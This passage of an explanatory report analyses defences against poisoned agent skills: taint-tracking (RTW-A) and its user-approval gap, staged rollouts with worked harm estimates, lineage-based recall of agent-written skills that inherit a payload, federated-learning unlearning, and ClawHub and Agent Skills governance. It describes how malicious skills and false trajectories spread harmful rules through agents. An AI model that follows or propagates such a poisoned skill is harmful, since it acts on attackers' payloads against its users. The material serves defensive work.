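The paper proves that no content under an attacker's control can complete the sequence, however many agents and files are involved. The proof assumes that the software intercepts every relevant read and action, that labels persist between sessions, that the system starts clean, and that the model cannot remove a label. It also assumes that the software always refuses a risky action after the model has read outside content. The actual policy allows such an action if the user approves it, so a user who approves requests without reading them could let the infection through.

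In tests on one framework, RTW-A blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated, and the agents continued their normal work. Zha and Wang withheld detailed results while the developers fixed the flaws, so it is unclear how much RTW-A slows agents down or how often it refuses something harmless.

Using RTW-A with a skill library would require a trusted source of skills. A skill from a public registry is outside text, so reading it would remove permissions the agent might need to follow it. The operator could treat signed skills from a quarantined library as clean, but that would include any poisoned skill the curator had signed. RTW-A also would not stop corrupted advice, because it lets a model keep summarising and analysing after reading outside content.

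### Staged rollout

An operator can limit the harm from a newly approved skill by giving it to a small share of agents first. Suppose 10,000 agents each use a skill five times a day, for a total of 50,000 tasks. A new version causes harm in 2.5% of tasks, and someone notices and reports one harmful result in ten. Each task then has a 0.25% chance of leading to a report, so the operator needs about 1,200 tasks for a 95% chance of at least one report. About 30 of those tasks cause harm.

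The operator then needs a day to investigate and withdraw the version:

| Release | Time to reach 1,200 tasks | Harmful tasks before the report | Harmful tasks during the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 agents | About 35 minutes | 30 | 1,250 |
| 100 agents | About 2.4 days | 30 | 12 or 13 |

With the staged release, far fewer agents are using the skill while the operator works out what to do about a problem. It does not reduce the number of harmful tasks that occur before the problem is discovered. An operator who could withdraw a skill within minutes of a report would gain much less from staging. The other 9,900 agents also have to wait several days for a version that is usually fine.

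The first 100 agents should do a representative mix of tasks, because a group that does no payroll work will not reveal a payload that affects only payroll files. A staged rollout also misses harm that starts after it ends. If the harm comes from a change to an outside web page, as in the AIR test, the skill has no new version, so there is no staged rollout to catch it.

### Recall

Deleting a skill from a registry prevents new downloads, but copies remain on users' machines and in other people's repositories. Anything else the skill installed also remains, such as the scheduled jobs that some fake updaters created. The attackers' servers may also keep running. In May 2026, Unit 42 found that the control server from the first ClawHub campaigns was still active more than three months after its public disclosure. Operators who blocked its address would have protected users who still had a malicious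 copy.

Agent-written descendants are the hardest to find. Suppose an attacker publishes skill A, which opens workbooks, and agents use it as an example:

| Skill | Written after reading | Contains the payload |
|---|---|---|
| A: open a workbook | Nothing (the attacker published it) | Yes |
| B: quarterly totals | A | Yes |
| C: payroll summary | B | Yes |
| D: import invoices | A | Yes |
| E: format a chart | A | No |

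If the registry deletes only A, the payload remains in B, C and D, and agents can copy it from there. Their names and hashes differ from A's, and honest contributors wrote them. Deleting everything that an agent wrote after reading A would remove B, D and E, but it would leave C, whose author never saw A.

With a complete lineage record, the operator can follow the links from A to all four later skills and quarantine them. A reviewer can then check them for the payload, discard B, C and D, and release E. The record must include every skill an agent read while writing a new one, since agents may not report which one they copied from.

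This approach would produce many false alarms, but far fewer than a scanner would in a large registry. In the main *EVOMAL* test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a recall based on lineage would have quarantined about 120 new skills, of which 53% were infected. That share would probably fall in later generations, because each new skill in the experiment had five others as examples, and after a few rounds most of the library might be descended from a planted skill.

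A recall should also cover the evidence behind a skill. If an evolver wrote the harmful rule from three false trajectories and the operator deletes only the rule, the evolver may write it again. Deleting only the trajectories would leave the finished skill in place, as in the *SkillJack* tests.

A recall would reach installed copies only if agents checked a list of withdrawn skills before loading any skill. The list could identify exact copies by their hashes, but modified copies would need their own entries.

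### Removing a client from a trained model

Federated learning has a similar problem when a server detects that one client was malicious. The server could subtract that client's past updates from the model, but honest clients have already computed their own updates from the altered model. Suppose the correct value of a parameter is 2, the model starts at 0, and the server adds up the updates. In each round, an honest client moves the parameter halfway towards 2.

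In the first round, the honest client sends +1 and the attacker sends +3, which makes the parameter 4. In the second round, the attacker sends nothing and the honest client sends −1 to correct the error, which lowers the parameter to 3. If the server now subtracts the attacker's 3, the parameter falls to 0. Without the attacker, it would have been 1 after the first round and 1.5 after the second. Subtraction overcorrects because the honest client had already undone part of the damage.

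In federated learning, the reliable way to remove an attacker's influence is to return to a version of the model from before the attacker joined and repeat the training without that client. This can take a lot of computation and requires the other clients to take part again. A skill library avoids this retraining because each skill either contains the payload or does not, and removing an infected skill leaves the text of the others unchanged. However, the library needs lineage records to find every infected skill, whereas in federated learning the model to repair is always known.

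### What registries and standards bodies do now

ClawHub has the best-documented screening of any public registry. When it began using VirusTotal in February 2026, it scanned skills after they were published. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub automatically approved skills rated benign, kept suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocked downloads of malicious ones. The Hacker News (2026) reported that ClawHub also rescanned all active skills daily, in case a harmless one had become malicious.

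Users could install skills before a review was complete, whereas a quarantine would hold back any skill with a missing verdict. In May, Unit 42 found a malicious skill still available for download while one of its checks was under review and another had no verdict.

In June, OpenClaw described a stricter process in which ClawHub checks each new version before publishing it. An AI agent reads the results of three scanners, along with the skill's provenance and the publisher's history, and rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. Each published skill also gets a card that lists its publisher, origin, abilities and check results. ClawHub verifies this information itself instead of relying on the publisher's description.

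The agent rated 38% of the skills in OpenClaw's released data as suspicious, and users who see warnings that often will probably start to ignore them. The system also focuses on what ClawHub publishes, and OpenClaw's announcement describes no way to disable a copy that a user has already installed.

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic gave the Agent Skills standard, which it had developed, to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block, is part of the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports more than 70 agent platforms that use the standard, 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installs. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain the standard, and a technical committee with members from several companies will guide it.

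The transfer does not change what a skill has to contain. Anthropic has proposed a roadmap with versioned releases of the standard, a formal process for proposing changes, and security guidance for people who write and install skills. The guidance could encourage operators to limit permissions and pin versions, but could not require them to. The roadmap does not include a shared format for lineage records or recall notices. Without one, a registry that removes a malicious skill has no standard way to alert other registries that host copies or agents that have installed it.
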